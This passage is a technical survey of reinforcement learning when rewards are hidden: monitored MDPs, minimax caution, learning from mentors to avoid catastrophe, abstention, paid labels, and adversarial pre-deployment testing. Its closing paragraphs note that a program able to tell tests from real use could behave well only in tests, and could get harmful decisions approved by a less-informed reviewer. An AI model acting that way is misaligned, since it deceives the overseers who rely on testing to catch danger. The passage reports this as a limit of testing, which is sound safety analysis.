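Parisi and colleagues compared their agent with five others, which explored through optimism, random actions or various bonuses for unfamiliar states, and ran each 100 times. Pure optimism worked best when every reward was visible and the environment had no randomness. Hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random made the purely optimistic agent settle on worse policies. Only their own agent found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every grid and monitor.

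### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

The convergence proof doesn't cover rewards that stay hidden whatever the agent does. If two possible worlds differ only in such rewards, the agent can never tell which one it is in. Mohammedalamen and Bowling classify problems by whether this matters for the choice of policy:

| Problem | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | some policy is optimal in all the worlds the agent can't tell apart | a button reveals every reward |
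| Unsolvable | no policy is optimal in all of them | the agent never sees the reward of one promising path |
| Hopeless | every policy is optimal in at least one of them | the monitor never shows any reward |

A hopeless problem is an extreme kind of unsolvable one. (The word is stricter here than in partial monitoring, where a single choice that the signals can't settle may be enough to make regret linear.)

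*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small unsolvable example. An agent at a crossroads can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest. It can never observe what happens when it goes left. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10, which is the lowest possible reward.

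Kazemipour and colleagues recommend the minimax-optimal policy, which is the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value. Here that means going up:

| What is on the left | Reward for going up | Reward for going left | Effect of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 0.1 | 1 | loses 0.9 |
| Snake | 0.1 | −10 | saves 10.1 |

If the treasure is on the left, the cautious agent loses 900 over 1,000 visits and never finds out. The rule does not depend on how likely each outcome is. An agent that maximized its expected reward would go left if it thought the probability of treasure there was above about 92 per cent.

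A problem with a permanently hidden reward can still be solvable in Mohammedalamen and Bowling's sense. For example, if going up led to a treasure worth 1, and no reward could be higher, the agent should go up whatever was on the left. Kazemipour and colleagues, however, call any problem with a permanently hidden reward unsolvable.

### When to stop trying to see a reward

An agent usually doesn't know in advance which rewards are permanently hidden. If it tries an action ten times without seeing the reward, it can't tell whether the monitor never shows that reward or shows it one time in 20. An agent that assumes the worst from the start will avoid actions it could have discovered to be good, but one that stays optimistic will keep trying to see rewards that are always hidden.

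Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode, an episode being one run through the task. In an "optimize" episode, the agent plans with a learned model of the environment and the monitor. It adds a bonus to rewards it has seen only a few times, but gives the lowest possible value to any reward it has never seen. In an "observe" episode, it ignores how large the rewards are and tries to see the ones it has never seen. It gives itself an artificial reward for each attempt, based on the highest plausible chance that the attempt will succeed. After n blanks, that chance is

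$$1-e^{-\beta/n}$$

where β is a constant that sets how confident the agent must be before giving up. If β is 5, the chance is 39 per cent after 10 blanks, 5 per cent after 100 and 0.5 per cent after 1,000. The agent therefore loses interest in a reward only gradually. In the practical version, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so they become rare.

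Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first finite-sample bound for monitored decision processes, which limits how many steps the agent needs instead of only promising eventual success. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value, judged in the worst-case world, on all but about

$$\frac{S A H}{\varepsilon^{3}(1-\gamma)^{5}\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, counting those of the monitor, and H is the longest possible episode. The smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all is ρ. If it falls from 100 to 5 per cent, the bound becomes 20 times as large, and Kazemipour and colleagues show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

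The bound is far too loose to predict how long learning takes. For a problem with 20 states, 5 actions and episodes of 50 steps, with ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 10<sup>18</sup> steps. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't provide practical settings, and they tuned their program by hand.

In one test, the agent has to cross a grid to reach a treasure while avoiding a snake and several cells whose rewards are permanently hidden. The new algorithm learned the minimax-optimal policy even when the monitor, once switched on, showed rewards only 5 per cent of the time. It needed about 30 per cent fewer steps when the researchers told it how that monitor worked. Parisi and colleagues' algorithm kept entering those cells because it never got evidence to correct its random initial guesses about them. It would eventually avoid them if those guesses were pessimistic.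 The new algorithm did better than theirs in 43 of the 48 combinations of grid and monitor from the earlier study, and about equally well in the other five.

The hidden cells in this test had a reward of −10, so pessimism about them was correct. The results are good evidence that the algorithm finds the cautious policy, but a test with high rewards in those cells would have favoured a bolder one.

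### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

These algorithms treat every state separately, so they can't apply what they learn about one plant to the next. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot uses a neural network instead, because its 10-by-10 room has more than 10<sup>21</sup> possible states. The network predicts an action's reward from what the robot sees, so it can also predict rewards in situations where monitoring is impossible.

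In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because watering might be harmful in the right half and no feedback would reveal it. But the network predicted similar rewards for similar plants, and the robot watered them well in both halves. The researchers knew the hidden rewards, so they could measure the network's error in both halves. Its average squared error in the right half was 1.004 times that in the left, so its predictions were about equally accurate in both.

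They then added cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering a cactus gave a reward of −1. The cacti looked different to the robot, but it watered them about as often as the other plants. The ratio of the network's error on hidden rewards to its error on visible ones rose to more than two billion, partly because it made almost no errors in the monitored half. If its predictions stayed between −1 and 1, the squared error on a hidden reward could be at most 4, so the error on visible rewards must have been around two billionths or less. Good predictions in the monitored half were therefore no evidence of good predictions about cacti, and the robot could not have calculated the ratio itself.

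To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. A cautious program repeatedly drew ten of these networks and improved its policy using the one that gave the policy the lowest reward. They tested it in a room where the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had five unfamiliar kinds of plant.

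The cautious robot watered ordinary plants 16 to 29 per cent more often than a robot that relied on one network. The single-network robot watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.8 to 8. The cautious robot watered that kind about a fifth as often. Watering those plants less is an improvement only if they don't need water, and the robot has no evidence about that. The method also relies on the networks disagreeing about unfamiliar cases, so it gives no protection when they all make the same mistake.

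### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Vanessa Kosoy studies a related problem in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone's life in Africa. Alice doesn't see the result when it happens and may never see it, but somebody could go and check.

Kosoy begins with a version of the two-world argument, in which two states differ in value but always produce the same observations. To exclude such cases, she defines a state by what the agent would observe under every possible way of acting. If no experiment can distinguish two situations, they count as the same state and must have the same reward. For a similar reason, an even mixture of two states must be worth the average of the two.

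She proves that for any continuous reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that always ends and whose estimate of the reward is right on average. The estimate applies to the moment the experiment began, because the experiment may change the state. In one of her examples, an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and work without seeing the result.

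In the earlier models, a monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. In Kosoy's model, experiments can take many steps, give noisy results and destroy what they measure. But she excludes permanently hidden rewards by definition, whereas Kazemipour and colleagues allow them and assume they are as low as possible.

Her regret bound applies to an agent that can see which state it is in but doesn't know what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight can tell gold from silver by sight, but has to weigh some balls to find out which metal is heavier. The bound assumes that:

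- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the agent starts with a probability distribution over the possible environments, and the real one is drawn from it;
- the agent knows an experiment for estimating the reward, and the experiment's expected length has a fixed limit;
- no mistake is irreversible.

Under these assumptions, Kosoy bounds how much less reward the agent gets, in expectation, than an agent that knew the environment from the start. She states the bound for agents that give more and more weight to the distant future. Its main term depends on how long the experiments take, how varied the possible reward functions are, and how much the agent's starting state can affect its later rewards. Another term, which depends on how complicated the environment's dynamics are, matters less in the long run but may be large in practice.

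The requirement that no mistake be irreversible excludes most situations in which the agent could be destroyed. Kosoy suggests that an adviser who knows the dangers could help in those situations.

An agent could avoid the problem of hidden rewards by treating its best estimate of each reward as the reward itself. Kosoy points out that this leaves the agent's expected total reward unchanged but can hide its regret. Suppose one of two actions always earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and no experiment can show which is which. If the agent thinks each action is equally likely to be the one that earns 1, it estimates a reward of 0.5 for both. It then has no regret under those estimates whichever action it takes, even though its expected regret under the real rewards is 0.5 per step.

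### A single decision without feedback

If an agent makes a decision only once and never sees the outcome, exploration can't help it. It can choose the action with the best worst case, or act on its best guess about the probabilities. At the crossroads with the snake, these two rules lead to different choices only if the agent thinks the treasure is more than 92 per cent likely. If the worst outcome on the left were a loss of 0.2 instead of 10, an agent acting on its best guess would go left at any probability above 25 per cent, while one following the worst-case rule would still go up.

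The agent may also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose it puts the chance of treasure between 10 and 60 per cent. With a possible loss of 0.2, going left is worth between −0.08 and 0.52, and going up is worth 0.1. Neither action is better at every probability in the range, so some philosophers would call them incomparable.

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Cluelessness* that we are in this position whenever we try to do the most good for everyone. We are unaware of so many possible consequences that our estimates of how much good any two actions would do are too imprecise to compare. He concludes that we can't justify preferring one action to another on the grounds that it does more good overall, and that we shouldn't always force ourselves to make a best guess.

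dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tests this argument with simulations. The essay was an entry in a competition for critiques of cluelessness on the Effective Altruism Forum. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the text and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results.

In one simulation of a single decision without feedback, an agent chooses between two actions, one worth u and the other −u, with no evidence about whether u is positive. Over 200,000 trials, an agent that acted on an arbitrary best guess averaged 0.001, the same as one that tossed a coin. Both averages are within the margin of error of zero, which is what an agent earns by doing nothing. This result was inevitable because the simulated guesses are independent of the truth. If the guesses were right 55 per cent of the time, whatever the size of u, the agent would gain about 0.08 per decision.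 The simulation therefore shows that acting on a guess based on no evidence gains nothing on average, but it doesn't show whether people's guesses about the distant future are that bad.

*The Learning Trap* also compares agents that do get feedback. They choose for 500 steps among ten interventions, about half of them harmful, or a safe option worth 0. The results are averages over 300 runs:

| Agent | Total value |
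|---|---|
| Uses a single prior for each intervention | 661 |
| Uses a range of priors, picks at random among options that no other option clearly beats | 670 |
| Uses the same range, acts only if an intervention looks good under all of them | 0 |

The difference between the top two is within the noise. The agent in the bottom row did not act in any run, because its most pessimistic prior made every intervention look harmful. The lender who rejects a whole group is in the same trap, which exists only where acting brings feedback.

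In a third model, an agent can stay in a familiar domain that pays 1 per step or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new domain pays 2 per step. Otherwise the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and goes back. Over T steps, entering gains T in the good case and loses 51 in the bad one, counting the step it wasted, so it is worthwhile if

$$p>\frac{51}{T+51}$$

For 100 steps this threshold is 34 per cent, and for 500 steps it is 9 per cent. An agent that knows only that p is between 15 and 90 per cent should therefore enter if it has 500 steps, and it doesn't need a more precise estimate to decide. But the model assumes that one visit reveals everything that matters, that the harm is limited, and that the agent knows how much time it has.

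DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He claims that impartial altruism gives no reason to favour any option, including inaction, so the choice has to rest on other reasons. He also objected that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all the ones that could reverse the verdict on an action. If the time available is very uncertain, the comparison may fail again. With p at 15 per cent, for example, entering the new domain gains about 32 on average over 500 steps but loses about 28 over 100. dan.pandori accepted that DiGiovanni hadn't argued for inaction, and thought they mainly disagreed about how much people can learn about the long-term effects of their actions.

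## Can advice, abstention or paid observation replace feedback?

A learner that never sees the results of its decisions can sometimes ask someone who knows what to do, or pay to have some outcomes measured. It can also decline to act when a mistake might be ruinous. Theorists have proved guarantees for all three approaches, but each proof assumes something the learner usually can't confirm from its own data.

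### Surviving every round

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies advice for a learner that has to avoid irreparable mistakes, such as a fatal crash. In its model, the learner sees a situation in each round and takes an action. The learner's reward is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe. It tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of surviving all the rounds.

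Small risks reduce a product much more than a sum. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per round, the sum of the rewards over 1,000 rounds falls from 1,000 to 999, but the chance of survival falls to 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. A 99 per cent chance of survival requires a risk of at most about 1 in 100,000 per round. An ordinary regret guarantee allows far more. A regret of √1,000, or about 32, averages about 3 per cent per round, and a learner that took this risk every round would have less than a 1 in 10 trillion chance of surviving.

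The learner never observes its rewards, because someone who survives a risk doesn't find out how large it was. Its only information comes from a mentor, who shows what he would do in the current situation whenever the learner asks. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and μ<sub>t</sub>(x, a) the chance of surviving round t after taking action a. Regret is then the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the learner's:

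$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

The goal is for this difference to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds. Total regret can be lower in a longer run because the learner knows the length in advance and is more careful in longer runs.

### Reusing advice in similar situations

If the learner is to ask less often, it has to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is nearly safe when the situations are similar:

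$$\big|\mu_t(x,m(x))-\mu_t(x,m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations times a constant L. Suppose L is 0.01 per millimetre and a radiologist recommends a biopsy for a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If a program then recommends a biopsy for a 3 mm spot, the risk is at most 0.001 higher than it would be under the radiologist's own recommendation for that spot.

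This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, there are problems in which the mentor is always safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and an opponent divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its borders. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without breaking the assumption, so the learner can't use advice about one section to find the safe action in another.

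Suppose L is 1 and the learner asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. If there are 10,000 sections, it never asks about at least 9,000 of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the learner guesses wrong in half of those 9,000 sections, it takes that risk about 450,000 times and survives with a probability of about 1 in 77,000. The opponent can't use too many sections, because narrower sections contain smaller risks. With a million sections, the learner would have an 88 per cent chance of surviving by guessing alone.

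The learner can succeed if it knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from ordinary feedback. A set is simple enough if its Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force, is finite. A finite VC dimension is also enough if no narrow range of situations comes up too often. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations that the policies can divide between two actions in every possible way. Rules with a single cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher one. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, so an opponent who controls the order of applicants can keep fooling a lender looking for a cutoff.

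The learner gives each policy in the set a weight. It asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer. In each round it picks a policy according to the weights, then checks whether the mentor has already recommended that policy's action in a situation within distance ε of the current one. If so, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

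When the learner departs from what the mentor would have done, it still copies advice the mentor gave in a similar situation. Each departure therefore adds a risk of at most Lε, and the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of departures. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* for any ordinary learning method that makes few enough mistakes.

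For example, suppose there are a million rounds, two actions, an L of 1, and situations described by one number between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the learner would depart from the mentor's choices at most ten times if it saw them in every round. If it instead asks at random in one round in 100, it may repeat each mistake about 100 times before asking and finding out, so it departs at most about 1,000 times on average. With ε at 0.0001, its chance of survival is at most 10 percentage points below the mentor's, and it asks about 31,000 questions, ignoring constants, mostly because situations are unfamiliar. Lowering ε to 0.00001 reduces the maximum difference to 1 point but raises the number of questions to about 211,000.

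The number of questions grows quickly when it takes more numbers to describe a situation, because there are more unfamiliar situations to ask about. In the 2025 version, it grows as T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup> for n numbers. Leaving out constants and other factors, this gives the following for a million rounds:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
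| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |

An X-ray image contains thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues say their method isn't ready for practical use and suggest that a set of earlier examples could replace many of the questions.

### Environments with no way back

In many environments, a mistake leaves the learner permanently worse off without ending the run. Plaut and colleagues call the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. Many earlier guarantees cover only how well the learner acts in the situations it reaches. By that standard, a learner in Hell has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

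The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the learner from the same point and compares their total rewards. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice from a similar situation leads to nearly the same probabilities for what happens next. They then prove that the learner's regret is at most T + 1 times its total added risk in the survival problem.

To see why, suppose that copying old advice changes the probabilities of the next situation by at most 0.01 in total over 10,000 rounds. In any round, the learner's chances of being in each situation then differ from the mentor's by at most 1 percentage point in total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner earns at most about 0.01 less than the mentor per round, or 100 less over the run. The same learner therefore avoids disaster and earns nearly as much as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof of sublinear regret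 for environments with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states.

### Doing better than the adviser

A learner that only imitates its mentor can't be expected to do better than him. Kosoy, whose bound for imperceptible rewards excluded irreversible mistakes, had dealt with such mistakes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). There the learner can hand decisions to an adviser. According to Plaut and colleagues, her learner eventually does as well as the best possible policy, even if the adviser doesn't:

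| | Matching the mentor | Delegative learning |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | infinitely many, with a measure of distance | finitely many |
| Knowledge at the start | a set of policies that includes the mentor's | a finite list of possible environments and their probabilities |
| Requirement for the adviser | follows one fixed policy, good or bad | takes only safe actions, and sometimes the best one |
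| Guarantee | nearly as good as the mentor | nearly as good as the best policy |

Suppose a mountain guide always chooses a safe path but takes the fastest one only one time in 20. A learner that trusts her to choose safe paths can try the ones she has taken, find the fastest, and use it every time. This is safe only if she never takes a path that could be fatal. If she sometimes takes one and survives by luck, the learner will consider it safe.

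Kosoy's learner also has to calculate the probability of each possible environment from everything it has seen, which is practical only for fairly simple lists of environments, but it doesn't need a measure of distance. If there are finitely many situations, it could eventually ask about each one.

### When the mentor is wrong

A guarantee that a learner will do nearly as well as its mentor provides little safety if the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor has a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe per round, he has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and a learner with a regret of 0.01 has a 36 per cent chance. If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, no learner can have a regret much above zero. Plaut and colleagues reply that important applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

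Advice can replace the learner's own feedback only if someone else has had feedback. In the two-world argument, a mentor solves the problem only if he knows which world he is in, and he must have learned that somehow. A surgeon who has seen thousands of patients recover or die can pass on what she learned from them. But doctors who withdrew life support from patients they expected to die never learned who would have recovered. A program that asked those doctors for help would copy their mistakes and still have zero regret measured against their decisions.

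A mentor may also be dishonest. Random checks can limit the damage, but only if someone can observe the outcomes being checked.

### When similar cases have different consequences

Similar cases can also differ sharply in their consequences. If the risk of cancer rises abruptly at 3 mm, advice about a 3.1 mm spot may be wrong for a 2.9 mm spot. Plaut and colleagues answer that a good description of the spots would treat these two cases as far apart. The learner needs a reliable way to measure how far a new case is from the old ones, but it doesn't need to know that description or the value of L.

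However, this still requires a measure of distance that reflects which differences matter. Someone has to know that 3 mm is an important threshold, and people normally learn such things from outcomes. The robot that watered cacti could see that they looked different from other plants, but it had no information showing that the difference mattered. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly recognizing unfamiliar cases is an open problem.

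Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, the learner must avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no learner can do this in general without asking the mentor too often, even when the set of policies is simple and the situations are random.

### Declining to act

Sometimes no mentor is available, or there are too many programs for people to supervise. *Learning When Not to Learn*, by Liaw and Plaut, considers a learner that can abstain instead, which always earns 0. If it commits, meaning it acts on a policy it already has, it earns at most 1 but may lose any amount.

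The learner sees a noisy reward after committing and learns nothing by abstaining, so it gets one-sided feedback, like a lender. Abstention therefore limits losses more than it makes up for missing outcomes. Liaw and Plaut's three main assumptions are that committing is worthwhile in one fully familiar situation, that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, and that the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

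Standard bandit methods start by trying every action, which can make the expected loss infinite here. Suppose the distance from the familiar situation is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on, and committing earns 1 minus the distance. Each possible distance adds 1 to the average, so the average distance is infinite, and so is the expected loss of a learner that commits in the first round without checking the distance. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can happen for any distribution with an infinite average distance.

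Caution doesn't help if every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, L is 1, and every situation is 1,000 units away. Committing might either earn 1 every round or lose 999 every round. If the noise is small, committing once would show which is true, whereas no experiment helps in the two-world argument. But one try loses 999 in the bad case, and never trying forgoes 1,000 in the good one. If the two cases are equally likely, any learner has an expected regret of about 500 or more.

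Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only within a set distance of the familiar situation and always abstains beyond it. It divides the area within that distance into small cells. It commits in each cell until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful, then abstains in that cell for good. The distance is the natural logarithm of T, the number of rounds, which is about 14 for a million rounds. If L is 1, a mistake inside the area therefore loses at most about 14, which the learner can make up over a long run.

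If n numbers describe each situation, regret is of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,s$$

where s is the share of situations beyond the limit. For any fixed distribution, s falls to zero as T grows, so regret per round does too. How fast it falls varies a great deal. If the chance of a distance greater than r is e<sup>−r</sup>, the learner can expect about one situation beyond the limit in a million rounds. If the chance is 1/r, it can expect about 72,000, and it abstains in all of them even if committing would be worthwhile.

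The bound is not very informative for runs of ordinary length. With one number describing each situation, a million rounds, and constants left out, its first term is about 1.9 million. A learner that always abstained would lose at most 1 million, since committing never earns more than 1 per round. The bound improves on always abstaining only after more than 20 million rounds. The algorithm also needs L and the amount of noise as inputs, and if the true L is larger than the value supplied, its experiments may be more dangerous than calculated.

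Another limit of the model, which Liaw and Plaut point out, is that no mistake is unconditionally irreparable, because any single loss, however large, becomes small compared with a long enough run. Abstaining may also be unsafe. A bank can safely turn down an investment, but doing nothing for a patient with internal bleeding is dangerous. If the reward for committing is hidden too, the learner can't find out where committing is harmful. Abstaining is then only the minimax-optimal choice, and it carries the same risk of missing something good forever.

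### Paying for a few outcomes

When outcomes are measurable at a price, a learner can pay to see some of them. Theorists call this label-efficient prediction. The learner makes a prediction in every round but sees the correct answer, or label, only if it asks. Plaut and colleagues build on an analysis that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues published in 2005. They prove that buying labels at random works like evaluating a random fraction of decisions. If the learner buys k labels on average over T rounds, its regret is at most T/k times the method's bound for k rounds in which it sees every answer. (The theorem requires that the bound's growth never speed up as the run gets longer.) The learner needs far fewer labels if one of its candidate rules is always right. The bound for k rounds can then be a constant, such as a limit of ten mistakes. If a label costs as much as a mistake, the total cost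 over a million rounds is at most

$$k+\frac{10\times 1{,}000{,}000}{k}$$

This total is lowest, at about 6,300, with about 3,200 labels. The similar calculation for the revealing action gave 18,900, but it didn't assume a perfect rule.

### Which outcomes to measure

These labels are for randomly chosen rounds. A learner with a large set of past records can choose which ones to label, and some labels help much more than others. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from records of states and actions without any rewards. Only a limited number of states could be labeled with their rewards, and the learning program replaced the missing rewards with zero or the lowest possible value.

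No simple rule for choosing which states to label worked best in every task. In one task, the agent had to get from one room to another through a narrow doorway. With half of the states labelled, the agent scored 0.7 out of 1 when those states were chosen at random. It scored 0.2 when they were the states its current policy visited most, probably because it rarely reached the doorway. In another task, where the agent walked along the edge of a cliff, labelling the most visited states worked better. It gave an average score of −87, close to the −75 from the best possible set of labels, while random labelling gave −1,236.

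Trying every set to find the best one is usually impossible. For example, there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 states out of 50. Chaudhari and colleagues got nearly the same results as the best set by adding one state at a time, always choosing the one that improved the resulting policy most. Choosing 25 of 50 states this way takes only 950 trials. But each trial uses the policy's true total reward, so the method needs a period in which someone can measure overall results.

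The best sets included states along the best routes and, in environments with random events, states from which an agent could get back to those routes. They also included states with large penalties, even when the budget was small. This supports using scarce labels for dangerous cases first, although the researchers could identify the penalty states only because they knew the true rewards.

A later method keeps the labels and uses them to predict the missing rewards. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*. Part of the bound depends only on the existing records, so labels can't reduce it. The rest depends on how uncertain the predicted rewards are in the states that the best policy would visit. Labeling the reward in a state that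 no good policy visits therefore helps little, even if that reward is very uncertain.

Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy would visit. The method, called SURE, uses the current policy to estimate which states lead to high rewards. It multiplies this estimate by a measure of uncertainty and labels the state with the highest product. The researchers measured how many labels each method needed to reach 95 per cent of the score of an agent that had all the rewards:

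| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Leads to high rewards | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| Running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

The percentages are shares of the distinct states in the records. In the large maze, 0.15 per cent is at most about 6,000 labels, compared with about 115,000 for random choice. In a fourth task, with two connected rooms, SURE needed labels for 3.17 per cent of the states. The results are averages over 50 runs. SURE had a similar advantage over random labelling when used with two other learning programs.

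Using the current policy to decide what to measure is risky. If the policy wrongly predicts low rewards in some region, the learner may collect few labels there, much as a pessimistic lender makes no loans to a group that would repay. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by also giving some weight to how often each state appears in the records. All these experiments assume that a correct label is available for any state the learner chooses. This is true in a simulator and roughly true for a hospital that can telephone its former patients, but even that hospital can't pay to learn the outcome of a treatment that a patient didn't get.

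### Testing before deployment

A learner can also get labels before it makes any real decisions. Christiano's plan does this by having one program search for situations in which a second program behaves dangerously. In a basic model of this plan, a reviewer can judge whether any record of the second program's behavior is catastrophic, including records from invented situations. Once the second program is in use, there is no time to ask the reviewer, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure.

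The model assumes that some policy never behaves catastrophically, whatever happens. The reviewer therefore has to judge the program's decisions, not just the results. Otherwise, a crash that no driver could have prevented would count against every policy.

With unlimited testing, the developers can solve the problem by searching every possible situation, adding any catastrophe they find to the training data with a penalty, and repeating until they find none. If the program needs at most ten corrections to learn a safe policy, the process ends after at most ten catastrophes. The search is difficult because even a program whose input is 100 yes-or-no facts faces about 10<sup>30</sup> situations.

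Random tests are a poor substitute when catastrophes are rare. If a program behaves catastrophically in one situation in a million, it takes about 3 million random tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a catastrophe. If a second program, trained to find failures, proposes situations in which catastrophes are 1,000 times as common, about 3,000 tests are enough. Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey worked on a bandit version of this idea, in which importance sampling finds rare catastrophic actions with fewer trials.

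Importance sampling estimates the rate of catastrophes in real use by weighting test results as inverse propensity scoring does, with real use as the target policy and the tests as the logging policy. In the example, each catastrophe found counts as a thousandth of a catastrophe. The developers can protect themselves against a poor search program by drawing half of the tests from ordinary use. They then need about 6,000 tests instead of 3,000 if the program is good, and about 6 million if it is useless, twice as many as with random tests alone.

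Ordinary random tests allow a firmer conclusion than a search that finds nothing, but developers need a very large number of them. For a 99 per cent chance of getting through a million decisions without a catastrophe, the risk per decision can be at most about 1 in 100 million. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million tests without a failure.

All these calculations assume that the tests cover the situations that occur in real use. If a real situation can never come up in the tests, no weighting of the test results can correct for its absence. Developers may not have imagined the situation, or may be unable to reproduce it. A program that can tell tests from real decisions could also behave well only in the tests. The reviewer also has to recognize a catastrophic decision. If the harm would appear only years later, or the decision looks harmless to anyone who knows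 less than the program, he may approve it, and the program will then learn that the decision was safe.
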